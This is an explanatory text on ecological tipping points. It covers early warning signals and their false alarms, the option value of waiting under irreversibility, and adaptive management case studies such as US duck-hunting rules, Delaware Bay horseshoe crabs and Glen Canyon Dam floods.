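Crossing a threshold can be hard to undo, so it would help to know when one is near. The best-known method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a threshold.

In the harvest model, a small disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^λ in each unit of time, where λ is a negative number called the recovery rate. Near the threshold, λ approaches zero, so the stock hardly recovers at all between one measurement and the next. Two ordinary statistics then rise. Autocorrelation measures how closely each value resembles the previous one, and it is approximately e^λ. Variance measures how widely the values spread. Each deviation from the average is what remains of the last one plus a new random shock, so the variance V satisfies V = e^(2λ)·V + σ², where σ² is the variance of the shocks.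 This gives

V = σ²/(1 − e^(2λ))

which grows without limit as λ approaches zero. The table applies these formulas to the harvest model, with shocks of constant size.

| Harvest pressure | Healthy stock | Unstable balance | Time to halve a small disturbance | Autocorrelation | Variance (1 at a pressure of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8.9 | none | 0.9 | 0.46 | 1.0 |
| 2.0 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.62 | 1.3 |
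| 2.5 | 5.8 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 0.83 | 2.5 |
| 2.6 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 18.0 | 0.96 | 10.7 |

Most of the increase in variance comes very late. Doubling the pressure from 1 to 2 raises the variance by only 30%, but the last step in the table, a 4% increase in pressure, more than quadruples it.

Dakos and colleagues tested these statistics on the same model. They raised the pressure steadily from 1 to 2.68 over 1,000 time steps, and the stock collapsed at about step 970. They calculated each statistic over a moving window of 485 steps, using only data from before the collapse, and measured its trend with Kendall's τ. A τ of 1 means a series always rises, and −1 means it always falls. Autocorrelation had a τ of 0.94, and variability rose too. In a second test, with larger disturbances and 10,000 steps, variability rose until about step 8,000 and then declined as the collapse approached. A manager watching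 only that statistic could have concluded that the danger was passing.

Fang and colleagues describe an analysis of sea-surface temperature and salinity from 1900 to 2020 that found the same signs, rising variance and autocorrelation, in the North Atlantic. These trends suggest that the ocean circulation there is losing stability, but they don't show whether or when it will collapse.

### False alarms and missed collapses

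Real records are usually much shorter than the simulated ones. Canada's research-vessel survey, one of the main sources of data on northern cod, covers 40 of the years between 1983 and 2025. In *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) measured how well warnings work with records of about this length. They used a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record from before a glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold. They then generated 500 artificial records from each model and checked how often a detector could tell the two groups apart.

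One detector looked for rising variance. The other, a likelihood test, compared how well each of the two models explained the record.

| Record | Data points | Collapses caught by variance, at 5% false alarms | Caught by likelihood test, at 5% false alarms | False alarms from variance, when catching 90% | False alarms from likelihood test, when catching 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
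| Water fleas | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

On the two real records, variance did about as well as guessing. The likelihood test did much better when it had many data points, but the conditions were favourable because the artificial records came from the same two models the test compares. A real fishery would fit neither model exactly.

Even a detector that beats guessing can produce mostly false alarms if few systems are near a threshold. Suppose an agency monitors 2,000 fish stocks, of which 100 are approaching collapse, with a detector that catches 25% of them and raises false alarms for 5% of the rest. The detector will flag 25 stocks that are approaching collapse and 95 that are not. About four out of five alarms will be false, and the agency will miss the other 75 stocks approaching collapse.

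Reported successes of early warning signals in historical data may also be misleading, because researchers often start by choosing systems known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings compare this with a criminal case that California's Supreme Court decided in 1968 (*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, 2012). Prosecutors had argued that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the offender's description. But in a large population, an innocent person may match, so a match alone doesn't prove guilt. Similarly, a stable population very rarely collapses by chance, but a researcher who searches the records for collapses will find some that happened this way.

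Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population under constant conditions and selected 266 runs in which it collapsed by chance. In many of them, variance or autocorrelation rose beforehand, as if a threshold had been approaching. A series of chance losses had carried the population steadily downwards, which makes successive values more alike and spreads them more widely. These signals should not count as successful predictions, because when they appeared the population was still under a strong pull back to its normal size, and most populations in that position would have recovered. A test based on fitting a model raised no false alarms on the 266 runs, although Boettiger and Hastings don't consider it immune to the problem. They prefer replicated experiments, where researchers can count the systems that did not collapse as well as those that did.

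Some shifts give no such warning. A sudden rise in fishing, or a chance shock, can push a stock over the boundary without earlier slowing down. If the pressure rises quickly, there may also be too few measurements to show a trend. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, add that slowing down can occur without a regime shift, and that the same sign may indicate danger in one system and safety in another. A controller that holds a stock steady can also hide the fluctuations that the warnings depend on.

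Interdependence adds another source of error. Fang and colleagues describe simulations in which one system drives another. As the first approaches its threshold, its fluctuations pass to the second, where variance and autocorrelation also rise even if that system is far from any threshold of its own. If a river's flow became more erratic, for example, the fish stock downstream might appear to be in danger when the problem was in the river. Methods that follow several systems together can help identify which one is approaching a threshold, but they are sensitive to choices such as the length of the moving window.

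### How common thresholds are

Ecologists also disagree about how often ecosystems have detectable thresholds. In 2020, a team led by Helmut Hillebrand, who later co-wrote the Norberg paper, combined 36 meta-analyses covering about 4,600 measured effects of pressures such as warming, fertiliser and fishing. If detectable thresholds were common, responses should vary more as pressure rises, because some ecosystems would have crossed a threshold and others would not. The responses might also fall into two separate groups.

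In 23 of the 36 sets, the response changed with the strength of the pressure. The spread of responses changed significantly in only eight, and three of these fitted the pattern expected from a threshold. None showed two separate groups of responses. The team concluded that gradual change with wide variation describes the data better, and that policy shouldn't depend on thresholds nobody can locate. It also worried that people who expect a threshold may treat any pressure below it as harmless, even though the data contain large responses to small pressures.

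Defenders of the threshold concept replied that pooled data inevitably blur thresholds. If every lake in a region turns turbid abruptly, but each at a different level of phosphorus, the average clarity of the lakes will decline smoothly as phosphorus rises. Hillebrand's team had found something similar in its own simulations, where moderate random variation was enough to hide existing thresholds. Short experiments may also end before a slow shift appears. *Special feature*, an overview of research on long-term records, many from sediments, describes several past ecosystems that reorganised in response to outside changes.

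Norberg and colleagues explain that a well-documented shift in one lake adds to the number of known cases, but estimating the share of lakes that behave this way requires also counting those that don't. Journals are more likely to publish a clear example than an ambiguous result, so the known cases probably overstate that share. The meta-analysis provides little information about any particular lake or fish stock. Someone managing one of these has good reason to believe that a threshold is possible, but usually has no reliable way to tell where it is.

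### Machine-learning detectors

Machine learning may find patterns that variance and autocorrelation do not show. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of simulated records to distinguish systems approaching a threshold from stable ones. *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions* (Chapman, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes one such detector, which sorts records into four classes. As with controllers trained in simulators, a detector that works well on simulated records may not work well on a real fish stock. The calculation about 2,000 stocks also applies to these detectors, however sophisticated the network is.

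In their August 2026 review, Fang and colleagues still describe AI as a promising way to predict tipping points, and they say the field is largely theoretical mainly because long, continuous records are scarce. Satellites may ease that shortage for systems visible from above. The review describes a recent statistical method that estimates stability directly from satellite data, without first removing trends and seasonal patterns. The method identified patterns of declining stability in the Amazon rainforest and predicted when glaciers would begin to surge. Fish stocks are harder to monitor this way because satellites cannot count fish.

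Even with a better detector, the manager would still have to decide what to do. Chapman and colleagues criticise this line of research for moving away from that question. A warning that a threshold is near does not determine a fishing quota, for example. The harvest model shows why the timing of the decision matters. At a pressure of 2.6, a 4% cut raises the healthy stock from 5.0 to 5.8 and leaves it much further from the unstable balance. Once the stock has collapsed, recovery requires a 31% cut, so it can be worth acting on a warning that is probably false.

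## The value of keeping options open

A fishery that cuts its catch this year can raise it again next year, but a fishery whose stock has collapsed may not get the fish back. Economists have worked out how much this difference should count in a decision. They use the term "option value" for the extra value a choice has because it leaves other choices open until more is known.

### Draining a wetland now or next year

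The idea goes back to two papers from 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* is about the development of natural areas. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* is about a ring road around Paris that would run through public forests. Cost-benefit studies often replace an uncertain value with its average. Henry proved that this leads to too many irreversible decisions, even for planners who don't mind taking risks.

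The argument has four premises. Once the road has destroyed the forest, nobody can bring it back. Nobody yet knows how much the forest is worth. Better information will arrive whether or not the road is built. When it arrives, the planners will still be free to act on it. If all four are true, waiting lets the planners choose after seeing the evidence, an option they lose if they build now.

Suppose a district could drain a wetland to create farmland. Draining it now is worth €10 million, and draining it next year is worth €9 million because the farmers lose a year of crops. If the district keeps the wetland permanently, it has a 30% chance of turning out to be worth €30 million, perhaps because it protects a town from floods, and a 70% chance of being worth nothing. Keeping it is therefore worth €9 million on average, so an analyst who compared only averages would recommend draining it now.

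If a survey will reveal the wetland's value within the year, the district can wait, then keep a valuable wetland or drain a worthless one. In millions of euros, waiting is worth

0.3 × 30 + 0.7 × 9 = 15.3

Without the survey, waiting is worth only 9, whether the district then drains the wetland or keeps it. The difference of 6.3 is the quasi-option value, the gain from being able to use new information after waiting. If D is the value of draining next year and K is the uncertain value of keeping the wetland, the general formula is

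quasi-option value = E[max(D, K)] − max(D, E[K])

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the first term the district chooses after learning K, and in the second it chooses beforehand.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, describe this number as a tax that would correct the choice of a planner who ignores the chance to learn. With a tax of 6.3, draining now is worth 3.7, less than the 9 from waiting, so the planner correctly waits. If draining now were worth 16 before the tax, it would still be worth 9.7 after it, and the district should drain now. The quasi-option value is never negative, so a positive value does not by itself show that waiting is best.

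A related measure, from the theory of financial options, compares waiting with the best choice available today. In this example it is 15.3 − 10 = 5.3, which is also the most the district should pay for the survey if it would otherwise drain now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, explains how the two measures differ, but OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses "quasi-option value" for the second measure. Published figures with that name may therefore measure different things.

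The example favours waiting because information is most useful when the choices are worth the same on average, and here keeping the wetland and draining it next year are both worth 9. If the chance of a valuable wetland were 10%, the quasi-option value would be only 2.1, and below about 5% the district should drain now. But the survey doesn't have to be very accurate. If it is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 12.8, and waiting remains the better choice as long as the survey is right more than about 58% of the time.

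The result also depends on how much it costs to undo the drainage. Suppose the district could drain now, collect the first year's crops, worth 1, and fully restore the wetland if the survey found it valuable. If restoration cost less than about 3.3, draining now would be better than waiting.

Developing the wetland is an all-or-nothing choice. When planners can choose how much to develop, the prospect of better information doesn't always favour developing less. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it favours developing less in more cases than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

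There is little evidence on how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified keeping more forest. But this effect was much smaller than the effect of ordinary valuation problems, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world.

### When only acting provides the information

If the district can learn the wetland's value only by draining it, waiting is worth 9 and draining now is worth 10, so draining now is the better choice. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company has to drill to find out whether a structure contains enough oil to sell. They expected such cases to be unusual among environmental decisions because, for example, biologists can study the plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down.

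Much also depends on how large the action has to be. If draining a tenth of the wetland revealed the value of all of it, and each part was worth its share of the total, the district could expect

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 15.3 = 14.8

This is nearly as good as having the survey. But a small trial may reveal little about the whole system. Draining one corner of a wetland might not affect flooding, even if draining all of it would put the town under water.

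Thresholds are a difficult case because the best evidence of where one lies often comes from getting close to it. A fisheries agency that always keeps its stock large avoids a collapse but learns little about how small the stock could safely become. Some managers have deliberately varied catches to learn more, but a trial that goes too far can cause a collapse.

### When waiting is the irreversible choice

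Unlike the wetland, an endangered species may not survive a year's delay. *Acting fast helps avoid extinction* (Martin, Nally and colleagues, 2012) describes how Australia lost the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a 3.5-gram bat that lived only on an Australian island in the Indian Ocean. Surveys in the 1990s showed a marked decline, and in 2006 scientists urged the government to capture the remaining bats as an insurance population. Monitoring continued instead. By January 2009, there may have been only 20 bats left, and researchers predicted extinction by June. The minister recommended a trial on a similar species, although people had known how to keep such bats in captivity for more than 40 years. On 1 July the government decided to capture the survivors. In August searchers found a single bat, which they couldn't catch, and they detected its last call on 26 August.

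The government had years of information about the decline, but the researchers who understood it had no authority to act. Keeping options open is valuable only if somebody uses what they learn, and that did not happen here. This is a real risk for threatened species, since *Half of resources in threatened species conservation plans are allocated to research* finds that plans devote half their resources to research and monitoring.

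Martin and colleagues contrast the bat with the orange-bellied parrot. In March 2010, the parrot's recovery team concluded that it would probably be extinct in the wild within three to five years, and within a day they started strengthening the captive population. The parrot's managers had an easier decision because they had been breeding it in captivity since 1986 and already held about 170 birds. Martin and colleagues also accept that the bat might have died out whatever the government did.

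Capturing a whole wild population can be a disaster too. In 1924, scientists in South Australia tried to capture the last 14 known toolache wallabies and accidentally killed ten. Brown, Tambyah and colleagues (2022), in *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation*, calculate when managers should stop trying to save a species in the wild and take every animal into captivity. In their model, managers don't know at first whether efforts in the wild will work. After n years of failure, the estimated chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), which is 50% at the start, 20% after three failures and 10% after eight. The population keeps shrinking in the meantime. The model assumes that capture has a 75% chance of success and that a captive population is worth two-thirds as much as a wild one. Under these assumptions, managers should wait until capture offers a better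 prospect than continued efforts in the wild.

Managers following the model would have captured pipistrelles six years before the population reached zero. They would have captured northern hairy-nosed wombats in 1985, the year the wild population began to recover, and so taken a 25% risk, on the model's assumption, of destroying a recovering species. Brown and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the method, not to judge past managers. Still, the wombat case shows that a rule strict enough to save the pipistrelle can also cause a serious mistake.

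Both acting and delaying on climate policy can have irreversible consequences. As the OECD points out, money spent on cutting emissions may be impossible to recover if warming turns out to be less harmful than feared, but the warming that occurs during a delay may also be impossible to reverse. A calculation that counts only one of these losses will favour the choice that avoids it.

### Who pays for caution

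The precautionary principle is a less formal way of dealing with irreversible harm. In the version governments adopted at the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. The principle doesn't specify how much caution is enough. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, adds that "irreversible" is poorly defined, since time runs in one direction and any loss is in some sense irreversible.

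The fisheries scientist Carl Walters, a pioneer of adaptive management, accepts the principle but objects to how agencies apply it. In Sustainable Fisheries UW's *Misuse of the precautionary approach in fisheries management*, he blames what he calls a virtual economic collapse in western Canada's salmon fisheries on harvest rules designed by cautious biologists and managers. A harvest rule sets the permitted catch for each estimated stock size. Walters argues that the people who write these rules don't bear the cost, and that the fishers who do have no say. Closing a fishery can put people out of business for good, so caution about fish can also cause irreversible harm. He would choose the rule with the best expected outcome for a community of risk-averse fishers. He says this rule would allow fishing to continue at stock sizes that would terrify many biologists.

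Commercial salmon fishers have lost a great deal. Their access has shrunk as wild salmon have declined since the 1960s, and research by Elias del Valle and others in British Columbia describes concern about whether they can stay in the industry. But it's less clear that excessive caution is to blame, and for some salmon populations the problem was too little caution. In 2005, Canada adopted a policy that was supposed to make conservation the highest priority. *Canada's Wild Salmon Policy* (Price, English and colleagues, 2017) assessed its effect on monitoring and on the number of spawning adults. According to a summary by the conservation group Raincoast, *Fisheries management and Canada's Wild Salmon Policy* (2022), monitoring continued to decline, and 42% of the populations rated Red, or threatened, would have had a better status if Canada had fished less.

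The same figure implies that less fishing would not have improved the status of the other 58%, so a general closure would have imposed costs on fishers with little visible benefit to many threatened populations. Walters's alternative also leaves out people with other claims on the salmon. One reader replied that First Nations have legal priority after conservation, ahead of the commercial fleet, and that the wider public also values abundant salmon. An expected-outcome calculation can include all these groups, but someone has to decide how much weight to give each group's losses.

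The wetland example shows that waiting can be best overall and still be unfair. If the district waits, the farmers lose 1 when the wetland proves worthless and 10 when the district keeps it, or 3.7 on average. The people the wetland protects gain 9 on average, so they could compensate the farmers in full and still be 5.3 better off. Without compensation, the farmers have good reason to oppose waiting.

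### Looking for an unknown tipping point

Pumping too much fresh water from a coastal aquifer can let seawater in, but nobody may know the water level at which this happens. Décamps, Gensbittel and colleagues (2026), in *A Class of Singular Control Problems with Tipping Points*, a paper first released in October 2025, work out how to use a resource with this kind of hidden threshold. In their model, the stock rises and falls at random while a manager extracts from it. If the stock drops to the threshold, the system changes permanently into a less productive one. The manager knows only how likely each possible threshold is, and chooses how much to extract in order to maximise

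E[∫ e^(−rs) dL(s) + e^(−rτ) U(X(τ))]

L(s) is the total amount extracted by time s, r is the discount rate and τ is the time the system tips. The integral adds up everything extracted until then. U(X(τ)) is the value of carrying on with the degraded system and whatever stock remains.

The best decision depends on only two numbers, the current stock and the lowest level it has ever reached. If an aquifer has fallen to 50 metres without damage, its tipping threshold must be below 50 metres. As long as the water stays above that level, the aquifer is in no immediate danger of tipping, and its managers learn nothing new about the threshold. A fall to 40 metres either tips the system or shows that 40 metres is safe.

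If F(m) is the probability that the threshold is below m, lowering the record from m to m′ tips the system with probability

[F(m) − F(m′)] / F(m)

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 50 metres. Going from 50 to 40 metres then carries a 20% risk of crossing it. If nothing happens, the next 10 metres carry a 25% risk, followed by 33% and 50%. The manager learns something from each safe step, but the next step of the same size is more dangerous because the threshold must lie within a smaller range.

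The best policy depends on whether the record low is above or below a critical level derived from the model. If it is below, the manager should let the stock grow to a certain boundary and extract only the surplus above it. This boundary is generally lower for a system that has survived lower levels. It is also lower than it would be if the manager knew the threshold lay exactly at the record low, so uncertainty makes the best policy somewhat less cautious. Random fluctuations can still push the stock to a new low even when nobody is extracting from it.

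If the record low is above the critical level, the manager should draw the stock down, even though this might tip the system. Sometimes the manager should do this all at once, because a manager of the degraded system would want to reduce the stock at least as far anyway. In other cases, one large extraction could overshoot the threshold and leave too little stock for the degraded system. The manager should then extract as fast as possible while still being able to stop the moment the system tips. This case has no exact optimum, because extracting slightly faster is always slightly better, but extracting instantly would remove the chance to stop.

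This advice relies on the manager measuring the stock accurately and noticing immediately when the system tips. Décamps and colleagues cite other models in which the stock crosses the threshold unobserved and the catastrophe comes some time later. With such a delay, a record low could be unsafe even if it has caused no visible damage, and fast extraction could push the stock far past the threshold before anyone noticed.

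Their solution also assumes that the stock tends to grow even from zero, and that leaving one more unit in place always adds less to growth than the discount rate. An aquifer that refills from rain may fit these assumptions, but a fish stock does not. Fish need other fish to breed, and a small stock can grow so quickly that leaving fish in the water is the better investment even without a threshold.

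The threshold in the model is also fixed, but in a real fishery it can move. In the harvest model that Dakos and colleagues used, a stock of 3 recovers at a fishing pressure of 2 but collapses at 2.5. A stock that once recovered from a low level may therefore collapse from that same level when more boats are fishing.

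## Adaptive management in fisheries, forests and rivers

A fisheries agency has to set a quota every year, even if nobody knows how the stock will respond. Adaptive management is a way of making such decisions so that each one also tests how the resource works. The ecologist C. S. Holling and colleagues set out the approach in *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Walters (1986) described how to calculate which action to try in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*. Agencies have since attempted it with fish, birds, forests and rivers, leaving a long record of how well people correct course in systems they only partly understand.

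### How the method works

People often can't settle a disagreement about a resource from old data, because past managers tried only a narrow range of actions. Walters shows this with the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia. For most years from 1939 to 1973, biologists knew how many fish had spawned and how many of their offspring reached the fishery four years later. Two curves fit these records. One implies that letting more fish spawn would raise later catches, and the other that it wouldn't. Managers had hardly ever tried this, so biologists could not tell which curve was right by studying the same records more closely.

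An adaptive manager treats the curves as rival models and gives each a weight, the probability that it is right. The manager chooses an action that does well on average across the models and records what each one predicts. After monitoring the result, the manager raises the weights of the models that predicted it well, lowers the others, and uses the new weights for the next decision.

Managers who use plain trial and error make no such predictions. They change something when it goes wrong and keep whatever seems to work. Lee (1999), in *Appraising Adaptive Management*, explains how this can mislead them. Agencies usually step in when a resource is in unusually bad condition, and a better year tends to follow an unusually bad one whatever anyone does. The agency may then credit its new rule for a recovery that would have happened anyway.

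In passive adaptive management, the manager acts on the best current estimate and learns from the results. This can work well if the action that looks best is also informative. It might not be on the Fraser, where a manager who believed the pessimistic curve would keep the number of spawning fish in its usual range and never see evidence against that belief.

In active adaptive management, managers choose actions partly to learn how the system responds. On the Fraser River, this would mean letting many more salmon spawn for several years and accepting smaller catches during that time.

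### One update, with numbers

Biologists have long disagreed about how much hunting reduces duck populations. If hunting deaths are additive, every duck shot is one fewer alive in spring. If they are compensatory, fewer ducks die of other causes when hunters shoot more, so the population falls by less.

Suppose a manager gives each model a weight of 50%. After a season with generous hunting rules, the additive model predicts 7 million ducks and the compensatory model predicts 8 million. The actual number typically differs from even a correct model's prediction by about 0.8 million, because of weather and survey error. The survey finds 7.2 million. How well each model fits this result is its likelihood:

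L = exp(−(observed − predicted)² / (2 × 0.8²))

Its new weight is its old weight times its likelihood, divided by the sum of the same product for both models.

| | Additive | Compensatory |
|---|---|---|
| Weight before | 50% | 50% |
| Prediction (millions) | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| Likelihood of 7.2 million | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| Weight after | 62% | 38% |

This rule for combining an earlier belief with new evidence is called Bayes' theorem. A change in belief of this size can alter the decision. Suppose generous rules are worth 10 points in the long run if hunting deaths are compensatory and 4 if they are additive, while moderate rules are worth 6.5 either way. Before the survey, generous rules were worth 7 on average, so they were the better choice. Afterwards they are worth about 6.3, so the manager should switch to moderate rules.

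The models' predictions have to differ enough for the survey data to distinguish them. If the predictions are 1 million apart, the correct model would reach a weight of 95% after about four years on average. If they are only 0.1 million apart, it would take nearly 400 years, because the evidence from each year is proportional to the square of the gap.

Small policy changes are therefore a poor compromise. Walters calls them tinkering, and his calculations favoured making either no deliberate changes or large ones. Small changes annoy the people who live off the resource and reveal almost nothing. Very large changes can cause unacceptable damage, so useful changes fall between these extremes. Leaving policy unchanged is not a permanent solution either, because the environment changes and old knowledge slowly becomes unreliable.

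Walters offers two ways to make the choice easier. Many resources consist of separate smaller stocks, so a manager can raise the catch in some and lower it in others. The total catch may hardly change, and comparing the stocks helps to separate the effect of fishing from that of a warm year. The manager can also invest in better monitoring and in ways to back out of a failed experiment, such as insurance for fishers, licence limits or help with retraining.

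### How often it has worked

Walters (2007), in *Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?*, reviewed more than 100 attempts at adaptive management, on problems ranging from endangered desert fish to the protection of the Great Barrier Reef. In most, nobody carried out the experiment. The few that went ahead had serious problems with monitoring. Walters traced most failures to three institutional causes: agencies lacked the resources for the extra monitoring, decision-makers were unwilling to admit uncertainty, and nobody was willing to do the hard work of planning and leading a complicated new programme.

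*Adaptive management of biological systems* (2013), a review by Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer, found that only 61 of the 1,336 articles in its search results included an explicit claim to practise adaptive management. These 61 articles described 54 separate projects, of which 13 had published monitoring data. Even those 13 differed greatly in whether they compared alternative actions or used an explicit model. Most projects were also short.

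An agency can learn without publishing in a journal, so more projects probably learned something than the 13 counted. Walters's standard was also demanding, because he counted a programme as a failure if it never ran its experiment, even if its workshops improved ordinary decisions. But successes would be common only if the true number were far higher than 13. Lee had already concluded in 1999 that adaptive management was more influential as an idea than as a practical way to learn about ecosystems.

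Allen and Gunderson's 2011 paper *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management* lists nine ways programmes go wrong. Some stall early because organisers leave out the people affected or keep planning and discussing instead of acting. Others collect results but suppress surprising ones, keep following a fixed prescription or never use what they learned to change policy. The list can help diagnose a struggling programme, but it does not measure how often each problem occurs.

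### Duck hunting in the United States

The best-known programme still running began in 1995, when the US Fish and Wildlife Service started using adaptive management to set duck-hunting rules. The Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024) describes the yearly cycle. Survey crews estimate the number of breeding ducks and the condition of their habitat. Questionnaires show how many ducks hunters shot, and metal leg bands show what share of the population that was. The Service then chooses one of a few fixed packages (restrictive, moderate or liberal), which sets the season length and the daily limit per hunter.

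For mallards in the middle of the continent, the Service began with four models that combined two hypotheses about hunting deaths, additive and compensatory, with two about how strongly crowding reduces breeding. It gave each model equal weight in 1995. By 2019, according to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service, the models with a weak effect of crowding held more than 99% of the weight, so the programme had largely answered that question after 24 years. The models with additive hunting deaths held 72%, which left the question about hunting unresolved.

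A likely reason is that the rules barely varied. Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Harvest Management Series, Part 12*, a podcast from a conservation group whose members include many hunters, covers 25 years of liberal hunting regulations. If hunters take a similar share of the ducks every year, the rival models make similar predictions about hunting and their weights change slowly.

The weights also depend on how biologists build the models. *AHM for Mid-continent Mallards, 2002 Revisions* reports that support for additive hunting deaths was much weaker under the revised models than under the old ones. A model can also gain weight just because the others are worse. All four models predicted too small a change in the mallard population between 1998 and 1999, perhaps because they all left out something important. By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had stopped choosing among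 four fixed possibilities and was using a single model that estimates the strength of each effect, with a range of uncertainty.

Johnson (2011), in *Learning and adaptation in the management of waterfowl harvests*, reports that the change in weights made harvest policy more conservative than in the early years. The policy is a table that gives a hunting package for each combination of duck numbers and habitat conditions. The Service still kept choosing the liberal package, so the new knowledge may have changed the table more than it changed the actual hunting seasons.

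The programme is passive, since nobody varies the rules to learn from the results. Johnson, Kendall and Dubovsky (2002), in *Conditions and limitations on learning in the adaptive management of mallard harvests*, compared it with an active version and expected the passive one to perform nearly as well. That finding depends on the models, goals and packages of hunting rules they assumed, and it may not hold for a resource with a threshold.

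Johnson, Boomer and colleagues (2015) credit the programme with reducing a long-running conflict over hunting rules in *Multilevel learning in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*. Johnson helped develop the programme, so this is partly an insider's assessment, but the programme has now lasted more than 30 years. It may reduce conflict partly because the parties agree on the models and the goal before they see the year's numbers, which leaves less to argue about afterwards.

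Agreeing on the goal was harder than doing the mathematics. Johnson and Williams (1999), in *Protocol and practice in the adaptive management of waterfowl harvests*, considered unresolved value judgements the greatest threat to the programme. The programme originally aimed to maximise the number of ducks hunters could shoot over the long run. According to Johnson and Pine in *Governing for Learning*, managers later realised the number shot was a poor measure of what hunters valued, which was taking part in the hunt and enjoying it.

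Similar judgements affect technical details, such as the population level above which the Service would not close the hunting season. It had to adjust this level in 2008, when it stopped counting Alaskan birds as part of the mid-continent population. Subtracting those birds gave 5.25 million, but simulations showed that two of the four hunting regions would then have 70% more closed seasons. Surveys could not determine how many closed seasons were acceptable, so the Service had to decide that itself. It chose 4.75 million, which kept the expected results about the same as before.

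The COVID-19 pandemic stopped the programme's main survey for two years, and the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had to set rules using predicted populations. A working group of federal and state experts has warned that the pandemic and budget problems have made the process less resilient. The Service's harvest surveys have legal protection, however, because it runs them partly to meet requirements in the Migratory Bird Treaty Act.

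Murphey (2026) reports for Ducks Unlimited, in *Waterfowl Season Outlook*, that the number of mallards in 2026 was 26% below its long-term average and the lowest since 1993. Ducks Unlimited scientists mainly blame several years of drought. The models still indicate that current hunting is sustainable, and Murphey expects the Service to recommend liberal seasons again for 2027–28. The drought explanation is plausible, but the models were developed during decades of liberal rules, so there has been little chance to test their predictions about stricter ones.

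The Service's approach to another species, the pintail, is closer to a deliberate experiment. Since the 2025–26 season, the Service has allowed hunters three pintails a day when the population is large enough. It plans to complete three seasons at that limit, spend two years analysing the results and then decide whether to adopt the strategy permanently.

The Service has also simplified its paperwork. Previously it had to publish at least four federal documents a year, and from 2018 to 2025 the last one appeared on average seven days before hunting began. Under the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Process for Authorizing Seasonal Migratory Game Bird Hunting* (2026), a memorandum sets the limits for three years, but officials still review harvest levels annually and can change the limits sooner. The first memorandum covers the seasons from 2026–27 to 2028–29, according to the Department of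 the Interior's *Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons* (2026). If the surveys continue, the change should not disrupt the learning cycle.

### Horseshoe crabs and red knots in Delaware Bay

Every spring, red knots, a kind of shorebird, stop in Delaware Bay on the US east coast to eat horseshoe crab eggs. In the 1990s, fishers took many more crabs for bait, and the number of red knots fell steeply. Starting with the 2013 season, the commission that regulates Atlantic coastal fisheries set the crab quota using an adaptive framework that linked the two species. Chapman and colleagues describe the framework as passive learning with only two competing models.

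Each year, biologists estimated the numbers of crabs and birds, and the framework selected a quota from a short list. For ten years it selected the same quota of 500,000 male crabs and no females. This protected the egg-laying females, but it also meant the data could not show how a small harvest of females would affect the birds. The estimated number of red knots stopping in the bay stayed roughly between 40,000 and 60,000, without a clear recovery.

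In 2022 the commission adopted a revised framework with more data and a better model of the crab population. The new calculations allowed some harvest of females, but conservation groups and thousands of members of the public objected, and the commission set the female quota at zero. In 2025 it adopted a procedure for setting male-only quotas several years ahead. Barring the harvest of females may be a sensible way to protect a threatened bird, but it was a decision about how much risk to accept, since the model had already taken account of the biological evidence.

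### Dam releases on the Tallapoosa and Colorado rivers

On the Tallapoosa River in Alabama, Harris Dam used to release water in bursts when electricity was valuable, leaving little flow in between. Starting in 2005, the power company added smaller pulses to make the flow more natural. For nearly a decade, government scientists monitored the ecosystem below the dam each year and used the results to update a model that compared flow strategies.

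Chapman and colleagues describe how much the scientists had to simplify to calculate a best strategy. The scientists reduced several species, water temperature, recreation and income from the dam to three possible states of the system, and an almost unlimited range of release patterns to four options. People still disagreed about how best to balance habitat and recreation. The dam's federal licence expired in 2023, and the argument over flows then continued in the renewal process.

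The programme at Glen Canyon Dam, upstream of the Grand Canyon, changed how people operated the dam. The dam traps most of the sand that once formed beaches and sheltered habitat along the Colorado River. In 1996, its operators released a seven-day artificial flood to lift sand from the riverbed onto the banks. Measurements showed that ordinary releases washed away sand from tributaries much sooner than scientists had assumed, instead of letting it build up on the bed for years. They also showed that the flood had taken much of its sand from existing sandbars.

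Operators therefore timed later floods to come after tributaries had delivered fresh sand. They ran two more tests, in 2004 and 2008, and in 2012 the government adopted a standing protocol that allows a flood whenever enough new sand has arrived. Operators had run five floods under the protocol by the end of 2018. The floods rebuild sandbars, but the bars erode again, so the floods have to be repeated and do not cure the loss of sand. The change in timing is still a clear example of learning, because a specific prediction failed and the operators changed the action that depended on it.

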